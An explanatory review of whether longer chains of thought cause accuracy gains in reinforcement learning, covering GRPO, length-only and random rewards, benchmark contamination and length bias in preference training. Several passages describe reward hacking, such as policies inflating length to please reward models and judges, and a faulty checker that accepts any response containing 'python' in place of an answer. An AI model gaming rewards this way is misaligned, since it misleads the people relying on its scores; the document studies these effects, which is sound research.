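# Length-only rewards and whether longer chains of thought cause accuracy gains in reinforcement learning

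## What question does a length-only reward answer?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes out some reasoning and a final answer, the program compares that answer with the known solution, and the training algorithm makes responses like the successful ones more likely. Accuracy and response length often rise together during this training, but researchers disagree about whether the longer responses cause the gains in accuracy.

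Training with a length-only reward is meant to test whether longer chains of thought cause accuracy gains. The reward depends only on a response's length, so the correctness of the answer doesn't affect it. The conclusions this experiment could support depend on how the ordinary training procedure works.

### One question, sixteen attempts

*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical problem, which is to find the smallest positive $a$ for which all roots of $x^3 + ax^2 + ax + 1 = 0$ are real. The answer is 3, and the checking program needs only that number to grade a response.

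Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses. Each training step samples several responses to the same question from the policy. Each sampled response is a rollout, and the rollouts for one question form a group. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used groups of 16. Every response consists of a chain of thought, which is the reasoning text, followed by the final answer. Response length is the total number of tokens (word pieces) in both.

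Suppose four of the sixteen responses end in 3. The other twelve end in some other number or are cut off at the token limit before reaching an answer. This cutoff is called truncation, and a truncated response usually gets no reward. The checker gives 1 to the four and 0 to the twelve, so the group average is 0.25. A response's advantage is its score minus that average, which is +0.75 for each of the four and −0.25 for each of the twelve. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the four and lowers the probability of the tokens in the twelve, more strongly where the advantage is further from zero. If all sixteen had been right or all sixteen wrong, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the question.

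This way of assigning credit gives a correct response the same reward whether its algebra was sound or its answer was a lucky guess. Within that response, an idle "Wait" gets the same advantage as the decisive step. The reward does not depend on length, so it does not prevent length from drifting.

The standard algorithm for such updates is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to estimate how well a partly written response will turn out. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm in *DeepSeek-R1*, replaces that network with the group average. The original GRPO also averages the loss (the quantity that training reduces) over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses, which is called per-sequence normalization. Many recipes add a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a reference model, often an earlier copy of itself. DeepSeek-AI's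 reward also had a second component, for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. A reward with only that component would be a format-only reward, which depends on the response's format and not on whether the answer is correct.

### Two curves and two opposite readings

DeepSeek-AI applied this procedure to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had not had the usual training to imitate worked solutions, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The average length of its responses to the training questions rose throughout the run.

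The developers took the second curve as a sign of emerging reasoning, writing in its caption that the model "naturally learns to solve reasoning tasks with more thinking time". They pointed to a growing habit of reflecting on earlier steps and trying alternative solutions, and to a sudden increase in the word "wait", which they called an "aha moment". They also gave a causal order, in which more thinking time fosters sophisticated behaviours and these raise performance. The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), weakens "fosters" to "helps with" but keeps the order. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) calls R1 "quite influential", and replication teams soon looked for rising length as a mark of success.

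Chen and colleagues ran one of these replications, training the base model Qwen2.5-32B to produce a model they named STILL-3-Zero-32B. They used about 90,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per question and no KL penalty. Responses started at around 500 tokens and grew gradually while the team raised the context length limit from 8,000 to 20,000 tokens. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 2.08% to 37.08%. Words associated with checking and correcting became more common, though the base model already used some of them before training.

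The two curves look much like DeepSeek's. Yet Chen and colleagues concluded that response length is "a consequence, not a cause, of performance improvement". The curves alone are compatible with length being either one, but Chen and colleagues could also draw on other experiments, in which they encouraged length directly.

### What could be moving the curves

The most direct possibility is that writing more text itself improves accuracy. A typical language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so a longer response involves more computation, and later steps can use whatever the model has already written. A longer response also leaves room to notice a mistake and start over. If so, anything that lengthens responses should help, at least up to a point.

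The cubic equation shows both the appeal of this idea and a difficulty with it. Before training, Qwen2.5-32B sets up the discriminant (an expression whose sign indicates whether the roots are real) but stops before solving for $a$. After training, its longer response works through cases, considers whether a value below 3 could satisfy the condition, and correctly answers 3. But the earlier response also contains an error, because its discriminant has the term $18a$ instead of $18a^2$. Another thousand tokens would have led to the right answer only if the model had used some of them to find that error.

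Another possibility is that certain habits cause both the accuracy and the length. Rewarding correct answers reinforces whatever tends to accompany them. If rollouts that verify a result or try a second method succeed more often, training makes those habits more common, and responses get longer as a result. Lengthening responses in some other way would then not improve accuracy. This account overlaps with the previous one because writing out a check takes tokens, so extra length may be necessary for the gains without being sufficient. The two accounts disagree about whether added length helps without the habits.

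In several runs, accuracy rose without responses getting longer, which suggests that the gains come from reasoning habits rather than length. When Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already wrote long chains of thought, copied from DeepSeek-R1, its AIME accuracy rose from 28.67% to 39.33% while its responses got slightly shorter. They suspect that training removed redundant steps the model had picked up by imitation. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning often shortens responses considerably while preserving or improving accuracy, even without an explicit length penalty. In *LORE* (2025), which concerns a model for judging search results, output length fell and then settled as the model improved, and its developers describe long chains of thought as an accompanying phenomenon. These cases show that accuracy can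 grow without length, but they are weaker evidence about STILL-3-Zero-32B or R1-Zero. A model that starts with thousands of tokens of copied reasoning has more it can cut, and judging search results may need little reasoning. The *LORE* developers say that mathematics and code typically need more. Neither case is much like a base model that starts at 500 tokens and faces competition mathematics.

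The loss function might also lengthen responses regardless of their content. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that because GRPO divides by response length, it penalizes each token of a wrong answer less when the response is longer, so the policy drifts towards longer wrong answers. They compared GRPO with their variant, Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by response length or by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Under both, length and reward rose together at first, but under GRPO, length kept rising after the gains in reward had slowed. Growth in length that brings no gain in accuracy is length inflation. An algorithm can also discourage length. DeepSeek-AI remark that PPO, as developers usually implement it, applies the KL penalty at every token, which may implicitly penalize long responses and keep length from growing. Part of any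 length curve therefore reflects how the algorithm computes its updates.

Finally, something outside the response may change both accuracy and length. In the R1-Zero run, both jumped at step 8,200 of 10,400, when the developers raised the token limit from 32,768 to 65,536. This is the closest the run comes to a deliberate intervention on length, but the higher limit also let the model finish responses that the old limit would have truncated. The jump is therefore good evidence that cutting off a solution midway hurts accuracy, but much weaker evidence that making the model write more improves it.

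The choice of training questions also affects response length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct was trained with the same algorithm, its responses lengthened on a mix of ViRL39k and the mathematics set DAPO-MATH-17K but collapsed in length on ViRL39k alone. *LSPO* (2025) treats response length as a proxy for how hard a question is for the model. The model also gets hard questions wrong more often, so difficulty can link longer responses to failure.

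### Why watching does not settle it

All of these paths can make length and accuracy rise together. Many quantities change at every update of a training run, and any two that trend upward will correlate, even if they are unrelated. Checking which curve moves first does not help much, because each update affects both at once. Repeating the run with the same recipe does not help much either, because the same quantities change together each time.

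If we instead compare long and short responses from a fixed model, the correlation between length and accuracy tends to turn negative. Chen and colleagues found that correct AIME answers from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 7,600 tokens and wrong ones about 19,400. Harder questions could explain part of that gap, but *Re²* (2026) reports that among 128 responses sampled for the same problem, longer chains of thought were also less often correct.

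The size of the effect depends on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divides each model's responses to the MATH-500 benchmark into ten equal groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaks at 93.3% in the third and fourth groups and falls to 44.4% in the longest group. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy in the longest group is 84.4%, a few points below its best.

Accuracy rises with response length over the course of training, but within a frozen model, longer responses are often less accurate. Both can be true, because a response may run long when the attempt is going badly, while the policy as a whole may still gain from being able to write at length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares separately trained policies and finds that accuracy peaks at an intermediate average length. The negative correlation within a frozen model is no better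 evidence about cause than the positive one over training, because nobody set the length in either comparison. The same process produced both the length and the answer.

### Replacing the reward

To isolate the effect of length, a length-only experiment keeps the base model, questions, group size, algorithm and token limit the same but replaces the correctness check in the reward with a score computed from response length. In the example above, a rollout's advantage would then depend on how its token count compares with those of the other fifteen, and ending in 3 would earn no reward. Training continues until responses have grown about as much as they do in an ordinary run. The checker is then used only to measure how many unseen problems the model gets right.

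A length-only reward tests whether training a model to write more is enough, by itself, to make it get more problems right. The reward does not depend on correctness, so training cannot reinforce habits for leading to correct answers, as ordinary RLVR does. A length bonus cannot isolate the effect of length because it adds a term for length to a reward that still checks the answer. If accuracy rises, the correctness check may account for the entire gain.

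## How is the control built, and what would each result show?

The formula that converts token count into a length-only reward affects what the policy learns. The simplest formula gives one point per token, with no cap. Rollouts then grow until they reach the token limit and are cut off before the answer, so the checker marks them wrong. This truncation is the only reason accuracy falls. Once all sixteen rollouts in a group reach the limit, their equal lengths earn equal rewards, so their advantages are zero and the policy has no incentive to produce shorter responses.

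A reward that peaks at a target length avoids this. If $L$ is a response's length and $L^*$ the target, the score can be $-|L - L^*|$, which is highest when $L = L^*$. (The next section covers preference training, where a target-length reward has been tried with PPO.) A sensible target is the average response length of the ordinary correctness-trained run at the same step. The two runs then follow the same length curve, but only the ordinary run is rewarded for correctness. One target for all questions is still crude, since ordinary training may lengthen responses to hard questions more than to easy ones. Experimenters could instead use the ordinary run to set a separate target for each question, which would reveal a little about the question's difficulty but nothing about its answer.

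### Small differences, full-size updates

After subtracting the group's average from each score, the original GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$, $r_i$ is its score, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average score and $s$ is the standard deviation. For example, a group of four rollouts might have lengths of 300, 400, 500 and 600 tokens and earn one point per token. The average score is then 450 and the standard deviation is about 111.8, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. A reward of a thousandth of a point per token gives the same advantages, because the scale cancels. Lengths of 447, 449, 451 and 453 also give the same advantages, so a spread of six tokens drives updates as large as a spread of 300 does.

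GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so shrinking the reward does not make the updates smaller, and the experimenter has to lower the learning rate instead. Dr. GRPO skips this division, so the scale of the reward does matter. One point per token would give advantages from −150 to +150, whereas a correctness reward gives advantages between −1 and 1.

The length-only run also gets more updates. In the correctness run, a group whose answers are all right or all wrong produces no update, and Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of faulty reward checks, that such groups are common. In the length-only run, nearly every group changes the policy because sixteen rollouts almost never have identical lengths. It is therefore fairer to compare the two runs at equal length than at equal step counts.

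A target-length reward also causes a problem once the model reaches the target. With a target of 500, rollouts of 498, 499, 501 and 502 tokens score −2, −1, −1 and −2, which normalization converts to advantages of −1, +1, +1 and −1. These differences are noise, but normalization scales them up to full-size updates, so continued training is much like training on random rewards. Giving full reward to any length within 10% of the target would avoid this, because all rollouts in that range would score the same.

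### The token limit and the KL penalty

The shared token limit should sit well above the target, and every run should record how many responses hit it. According to Gupta and Joshi, penalizing these truncated responses adds noise to the reward, while leaving them out of the loss helps when the limit is short but not when it is long. In a length-only run, leaving them out discards the longest rollouts, which score highest under an unlimited reward.

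The KL penalty affects how the policy lengthens its chains of thought. The policy can easily add tokens by repeating a sentence or restating the question, and the penalty discourages this wherever the reference model would rarely do it. If the penalty is too strong, length may not grow at all. Flat accuracy could therefore mean that the model learned to pad, if there was no penalty, or that the policy hardly changed, if there was one. Both versions are worth running.

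Neither setting can produce behaviour that the base model never samples. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) link the success of this kind of training to whether the base model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability. If none of the longer rollouts contains a real second check of the answer, rewarding length cannot make such checks more common.

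### The comparison runs

The length-only run needs three comparison runs. A run with the ordinary correctness reward shows how large the gain to be explained is. A format-only run measures how much of that gain comes from learning to put the answer where the checker reads it. The third run rewards short responses. If it raises accuracy as much as the length-only run does, length is a poor explanation for either gain.

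A constant reward gives every rollout the same score, so every advantage is zero and the reward produces no update. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A KL penalty has no effect at the start, because the policy begins as a copy of its reference. The constant run should therefore reproduce the base model. If its accuracy differs from the base model's, the code has a bug or the evaluation is noisy.

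Random rewards, by contrast, still change the policy. If a coin toss gives each rollout a reward of 1 or 0, the advantages average out to zero over many tosses, but almost every group contains some 1s and some 0s, so the policy moves. This run shows how training changes the model when the reward carries no information about correctness or length.

### What each outcome would support

| Response length | Accuracy | What the result supports | What it leaves open |
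|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Training for length is enough to raise accuracy in this model | Whether length, a habit that came with it, or the act of training produced the gain |
| Up | Flat | Training for length is not enough | Whether correctness training needs the extra length; how much of the new text is padding |
| Up | Down | The added text does harm, or truncation removes answers | Whether accuracy recovers under a higher token limit |
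| Not up | Up | Something other than length raised accuracy | Whether it was format, the drift of training or a low baseline |
| Not up | Flat | Nothing about length, because the intervention failed | Whether a weaker KL penalty or longer training would lengthen responses |
| Not up | Down | The updates damaged the model | Whether length would have helped in a stable run |

The experiment tests whether training for length is sufficient to improve accuracy, not whether length is necessary. Even if responses double in length and accuracy stays flat, a model rewarded for correct answers might still need its extra tokens to work through cases and test candidate answers. The length-only model may have added tokens that did nothing useful. To test necessity, an experimenter would keep the correctness reward and stop responses from getting longer.

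A gain is also hard to attribute to length because the training changes content too. It lengthens the policy's outputs by making the text of longer rollouts more probable, whatever else that text contains. If the longer rollouts are the ones in which the model tests its answers, rewarding length also rewards testing.

A length-only reward can also unintentionally favour wrong answers on average. *Re²* found that, among responses to the same problem, longer ones were less often correct. If accuracy stays flat under such a reward, that is weaker evidence against length than it seems, because the bias towards wrong answers could have offset a benefit from length.

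The effect of rewarding a feature depends on what accompanies that feature, as two experiments with the word "python" show. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewarded responses if and only if they contained that word. Within 20 steps, more than 99% of the answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, contained Python code, and its accuracy rose. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker for arithmetic tasks wrongly accepted any response containing the same word. Accuracy on the first attempt ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code to work out the answer, whereas in the arithmetic tasks the word could replace the answer. Longer responses could likewise either help a model work out the answer or take the place of one.

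### Random rewards that raise accuracy

The top row of the table is easy to misread without the random run. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several rewards and tested it on MATH-500, where it started at 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, and assigning rewards at random raised it by 21.4. Rewarding only answers that matched a known wrong label raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding any answer inside the required box, right or wrong, raised it by 13.8.

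They also varied the coin's odds. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001 all eventually led to gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. A probability of zero makes the reward constant, and it changed nothing.

A length-only reward that raised this model's accuracy by 20 points would therefore have done only as well as a random reward. On other model families, including versions of Llama 3 and OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public, the same random rewards mostly had no effect or lowered accuracy. Qwen's gains were also smaller on newer questions. On AIME 2025, which postdates the training data of every model in the study, rewards other than the one based on correct answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

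Much of the gain came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B writing code more often. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 responses already contained Python code, although it couldn't run the code. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as high as 95.6%. Shao and colleagues traced 58.3% of the average gain across their rewards to questions on which the model switched from prose to code.

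They then manipulated the habit directly by forcing Qwen2.5-Math-7B to open with a sentence about using Python, which raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%, because that model was less accurate when it reasoned in code than in prose.

Code explains only part of the gains. When the researchers withheld the reward from any response containing code, the format reward stopped helping, but the wrong-label reward still gave its full gain on MATH-500. They suggest that training also brought out other useful behaviors, such as less repetition.

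A length-only run on this model would have the same problem. If the model's code solutions are longer than its prose ones, rewarding length will favor code, and accuracy may rise with length even if the extra tokens contribute nothing. Counting code responses in every run would reveal this, but other habits would have to be counted separately.

### Is clipping responsible?

Shao and colleagues attribute random rewards' tendency to favour an existing habit to clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO place on how far an update can move a token's probability. The algorithm divides the token's new probability by the one it had when the policy sampled the rollout. When this ratio leaves a band, commonly 0.8 to 1.2, clipping removes the gradient that would push it further out but keeps the gradient that would bring it back.

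With random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average inside the band, and outside it only the push back toward the band remains. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with two tokens in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6, and corrections can push it back from either side. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so corrections can only push it up. Tokens that the model already prefers therefore become more likely.

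Shao and colleagues tested this by switching clipping off in the code and, in two other set-ups, by making only one update per set of rollouts, so that clipping never takes effect. Over 650 steps, code use and accuracy rose together only in the run with clipping. Unclipped runs with other random seeds (the starting values for the random draws) went up or down by chance. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, but in the abstract of the February 2026 revision they give clipping as the explanation.

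Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the comparison on the same model with the same main settings, including a KL coefficient of zero, and got nearly the opposite result. Across several independent runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. They did find that clipping made the policy more certain of its choices, but accuracy could rise whether certainty rose or fell.

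Wide variation between seeds under random rewards would help explain the two teams' conflicting runs. Chen, Li and colleagues also report an objection from Oertell and colleagues, whose random-reward runs did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Clipping may contribute, but these experiments do not show that it is the cause.

### Is it memorized test questions?

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training data included test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. It also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after the Qwen models, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

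They then generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have memorized, with 700 for training and 300 for testing at each level of difficulty. Rewarding accurate answers improved Qwen steadily. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains or none, and the gains faded as the expressions grew from five steps to ten.

After this, it is hard to dispute that MATH-500 is contaminated, but the arithmetic test differs from it in more than familiarity. The arithmetic answers run to many decimal places, and Wu and colleagues had to give partial credit because exact matches were so rare. Random rewards might fail on this test because it is hard for the model, whether or not it is new.

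Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the trained model. As training on wrong labels continued, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned higher probability to the MATH-500 answers but became worse at predicting the full text. Llama and OLMo did not show this pattern. The team traced answer retrieval to layers 18 to 20, and they could raise or lower accuracy on the contaminated questions by strengthening or weakening particular neurons. On LiveMathBench, correct, incorrect and random rewards all produced small gains on the same questions, and the team attributed these gains to format.

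Memorization explains much of the result on MATH-500, but gains also appear on tasks where memorization is an unlikely cause. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two types of task, called Operation and Counterfactual.

An artificially low starting score can also exaggerate the gain from training. Wu and colleagues found that the chat template, the standard wrapping around a prompt, sharply lowered the accuracy of the untrained Qwen models. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain only restored the accuracy it had without the template. Shao and colleagues found that even meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could raise the model's initial accuracy. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several such papers with official or standardized evaluations, and argue that a trained model should at least outscore the untrained model given a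 few worked examples in its prompt. A length-only experiment should therefore use the untrained model's score with its best ordinary prompt as the baseline.

### Do stronger models gain more?

Chen, Li and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already good at the task, because when most responses in a group are correct, most of the random rewards go to correct responses. They used random rewards to train R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but then training became unstable and accuracy dropped sharply. It also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. When they trained on harder AIME problems instead, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without improving much, while stronger models improved.

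The distilled Llama result shows that the effect is not specific to Qwen. It is weaker evidence against contamination, because the researchers acknowledge that both the base model and the teacher showed signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

Their mathematics also does not fully support the proposal, because it does not explain why the curves of strong models rise. If $n_c$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group are correct, ideal rewards would give the correct ones a total advantage of $n_c(G-n_c)/G$ before division by the standard deviation. The average loss of advantage from random rewards, by their formula, is the same amount, so random rewards give correct responses no net advantage on average, however strong the model is. The average loss is smaller with 14 correct rollouts out of 16 than with 8 (1.75 against 4), which fits the steadier curves of strong models.

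Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the model from the effect of the responses it was trained on. They took two checkpoints (saved stages of training) of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its general pre-training and one after a further 5 billion tokens of more selective data. They trained both on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, in 16 paired runs on synthetic arithmetic problems. When trained on responses from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. When trained on responses from the later checkpoint, the earlier model gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7.

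The quality of the responses mattered, as Chen, Li and colleagues would expect, but it cannot explain why two models gained differently from the same responses. The later checkpoint began at only 13.5% accuracy, so a model can benefit without being mostly right. Memorized answers are an unlikely explanation because the problems were generated for the experiment.

The prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run of another OLMo checkpoint. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23%. The instruction alone was apparently enough to bring out mathematical habits that the random updates could act on.

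### Random rewards as a probe

Mao and colleagues use the term reachability for how much a model can improve under a fixed training procedure and budget. They estimate one form of it from the average gain under random rewards. A random reward carries no information about which responses are correct, so any gain must come from the model's existing abilities and the information in the prompt. Current accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model can improve. Two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

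Checkpoints along OLMo-2's training history responded in three ways. After 34 billion tokens, neither correct nor random rewards helped by more than half a point. At the end of pre-training, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points and random rewards only 4.3. A slightly later checkpoint gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards, mostly from four of its eight runs, which reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. This response didn't last, and across twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

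With that much variation, either reward could look better by chance if we compared only one length-only run with one random-reward run, so each reward needs several seeds. In its 2026 conference version, *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing training methods on several model families and including spurious rewards as diagnostic controls.

The OLMo checkpoint from the end of pre-training seems particularly well suited to testing a length-only reward. Rewarding correct answers has a large effect on this checkpoint and random rewards have a small effect, so a substantial gain from rewarding length would be hard to attribute to training alone. But simple arithmetic may not need long responses, so a fair test would also require problems on which rewarding correct answers makes the same checkpoint write more.

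## What happened when preference training rewarded only length?

The length-only reward comes from a different kind of training, which teaches models to write responses people prefer. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues replaced the usual reward with a formula based on token count. Their models improved about as much as those trained with the usual reward, at least according to the automated judges that compared the responses.

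Many requests to a chatbot have no single right answer that a program could check. In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers instead collect pairs of responses with the better one labeled. They train a second model, the reward model, to give the better response in each pair a higher score, then use PPO to train the policy to write responses that score highly. Unlike an answer checker, a reward model scores the whole response, and it can learn to reward anything that tends to accompany the preferred responses in its training data, including length.

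Singhal and colleagues used three sets of preference pairs. WebGPT contains questions with long-form answers that human annotators compared. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as better. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both responses, under prompts designed to make one worse. The longer response was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs.

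The reward models relied on length more than these modest figures suggest. When they scored eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Standard PPO started with Llama-7B models that had already learned to imitate good responses, and raised their average response length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

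### How much of the reward came from length?

PPO might have raised the reward by making responses better or only by making them longer. To separate these effects, Singhal and colleagues grouped responses from before and after PPO into length buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards within each bucket. On WebGPT, PPO raised the average reward by 0.82, but by only 0.02 among responses of similar length. The share of the gain that length did not explain was therefore 2% on WebGPT, compared with 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD.

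Stack's higher unexplained share may partly reflect the token limit. The starting model's responses were already close to the limit, so PPO could not gain much reward by lengthening them. The WebGPT figure is also uncertain, because few responses from before and after PPO were similar in length. So Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. The unexplained share on WebGPT rose to 15%, but most of the gain still came from longer responses.

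These figures describe the reward model's scores, which may not reflect response quality. The analysis is also observational, so longer responses may have scored higher because they contained more information. The length-only run was a more direct test.

### The length-only run

With $L$ again as the response's length and $L^*$ as the target, the reward was

$$r = 1 - \left|\frac{L}{L^*} - 1\right|$$

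The target lengths were 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. On RLCD, for example, a response of 60 tokens received a reward of 0.5, one of 120 received 1 and one of 150 received 0.75. On WebGPT, the researchers also capped responses at 156 tokens during training, so none could exceed the target and the reward was the length divided by 156.

They also ran the same length-only training without the KL penalty. In another variation, they did no training and kept the longest of eight responses sampled from the starting model.

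The evaluation compared each method's responses with the starting model's on 500 held-out prompts per dataset. OpenAI models were prompted to choose the better response in each pair, a common substitute for using human raters. A win rate of 50% means no improvement over the starting model.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 tokens, 50% | 203 tokens, 50% | 59 tokens, 50% |
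| Standard PPO | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| Length-only PPO | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| Length-only PPO without KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of 8 samples | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

Length-only PPO came within two points of standard PPO on every dataset. With 500 comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so differences this small could easily be chance. By this measure, reward models trained on thousands of preference pairs did no better than a formula based only on response length.

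### Why the longest samples did worse

On WebGPT, the length-only model averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of its comparisons, while the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. These results don't fit the explanation that length-only training worked by supplying the long responses judges liked.

Ignoring ties, the longest of eight responses should be longer than a fresh response from the same model about eight times in nine, so a judge that always chose the longer response would have given these samples a win rate of about 89%. RLCD shows the same pattern as WebGPT, with win rates of 64% for length-only PPO and 52% for the longest samples, although the longest samples had more tokens. Stack was the only dataset where choosing the longest sample worked about as well as training.

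So on two of the three datasets, training for length also changed the responses in some other way, and the judges preferred the result. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible. The penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy may have had to lengthen its responses by being more descriptive.

The runs without the penalty give this idea some support. On RLCD, removing the penalty lowered the win rate from 64% to 51%, while average length rose to 163 tokens, above the target of 120. But the win rate dropped only three points on WebGPT and one on Stack, so most of the evidence comes from RLCD.

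There are other possible explanations. Responses sometimes run long because their reasoning has become incoherent. Choosing the longest of eight would favour such responses, whereas training changes what the model typically writes. The experiment also had no random-reward run, so some of the improvement could have come from training itself, whatever the reward, as happened with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500.

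Rewarding shorter responses can have side effects too. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using GRPO and a reward model, and subtracted a penalty proportional to the number of tokens. Responses got shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence in its answers and got fewer questions right on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge with free-form answers. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift. It's less clear whether accuracy fell because the model had become overconfident or because shorter responses left out something useful.

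### PPO did not always lengthen responses

Singhal and colleagues also tested whether PPO makes responses longer regardless of the reward. They trained a reward model to score harmless responses higher. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, perhaps because a brief refusal is often harmless. PPO with this reward did not lengthen responses, so the growth in the other runs seems to have come mainly from the reward models.

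Changing the preference data gave mixed results. The researchers removed pairs until longer responses were preferred no more often than shorter ones. On Stack, PPO with the resulting reward model produced responses averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and the judges preferred them to standard PPO's responses 57% of the time.

On RLCD, however, the correlation between reward and length remained at 0.62 after balancing. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation, but the reward model then identified the preferred response only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. Most of what the reward model had learned from WebGPT may have been length.

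### Do the judges favour length?

Singhal and colleagues warn that their judges may have been biased towards longer responses. Published replications of the length-only run are hard to find, and later work has focused on measuring and correcting this judge bias.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how large the bias toward longer responses can be. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model. When the researchers prompted the baseline model to be concise, its win rate against its ordinary responses was 22.9%. When they prompted it to give as much detail as possible, its win rate was 64.3%. Length may not explain the whole difference, because a concise response may also leave out things that a reader would want.

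Their correction uses a regression to predict the judge's choices from three things: which model wrote the response, how difficult the instruction is and how much the two responses differ in length. In simplified form, the predicted probability of a win is

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(m + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + d\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model contributes $m$ and the instruction contributes $d$, while $\Delta$ is the difference in length and $s$ is the standard deviation of such differences. The fitted number $\phi$ gives the strength of the length effect, and the tanh function limits the effect of very large differences. Setting $\Delta$ to zero gives an estimate of the win rate if both responses had been equally long.

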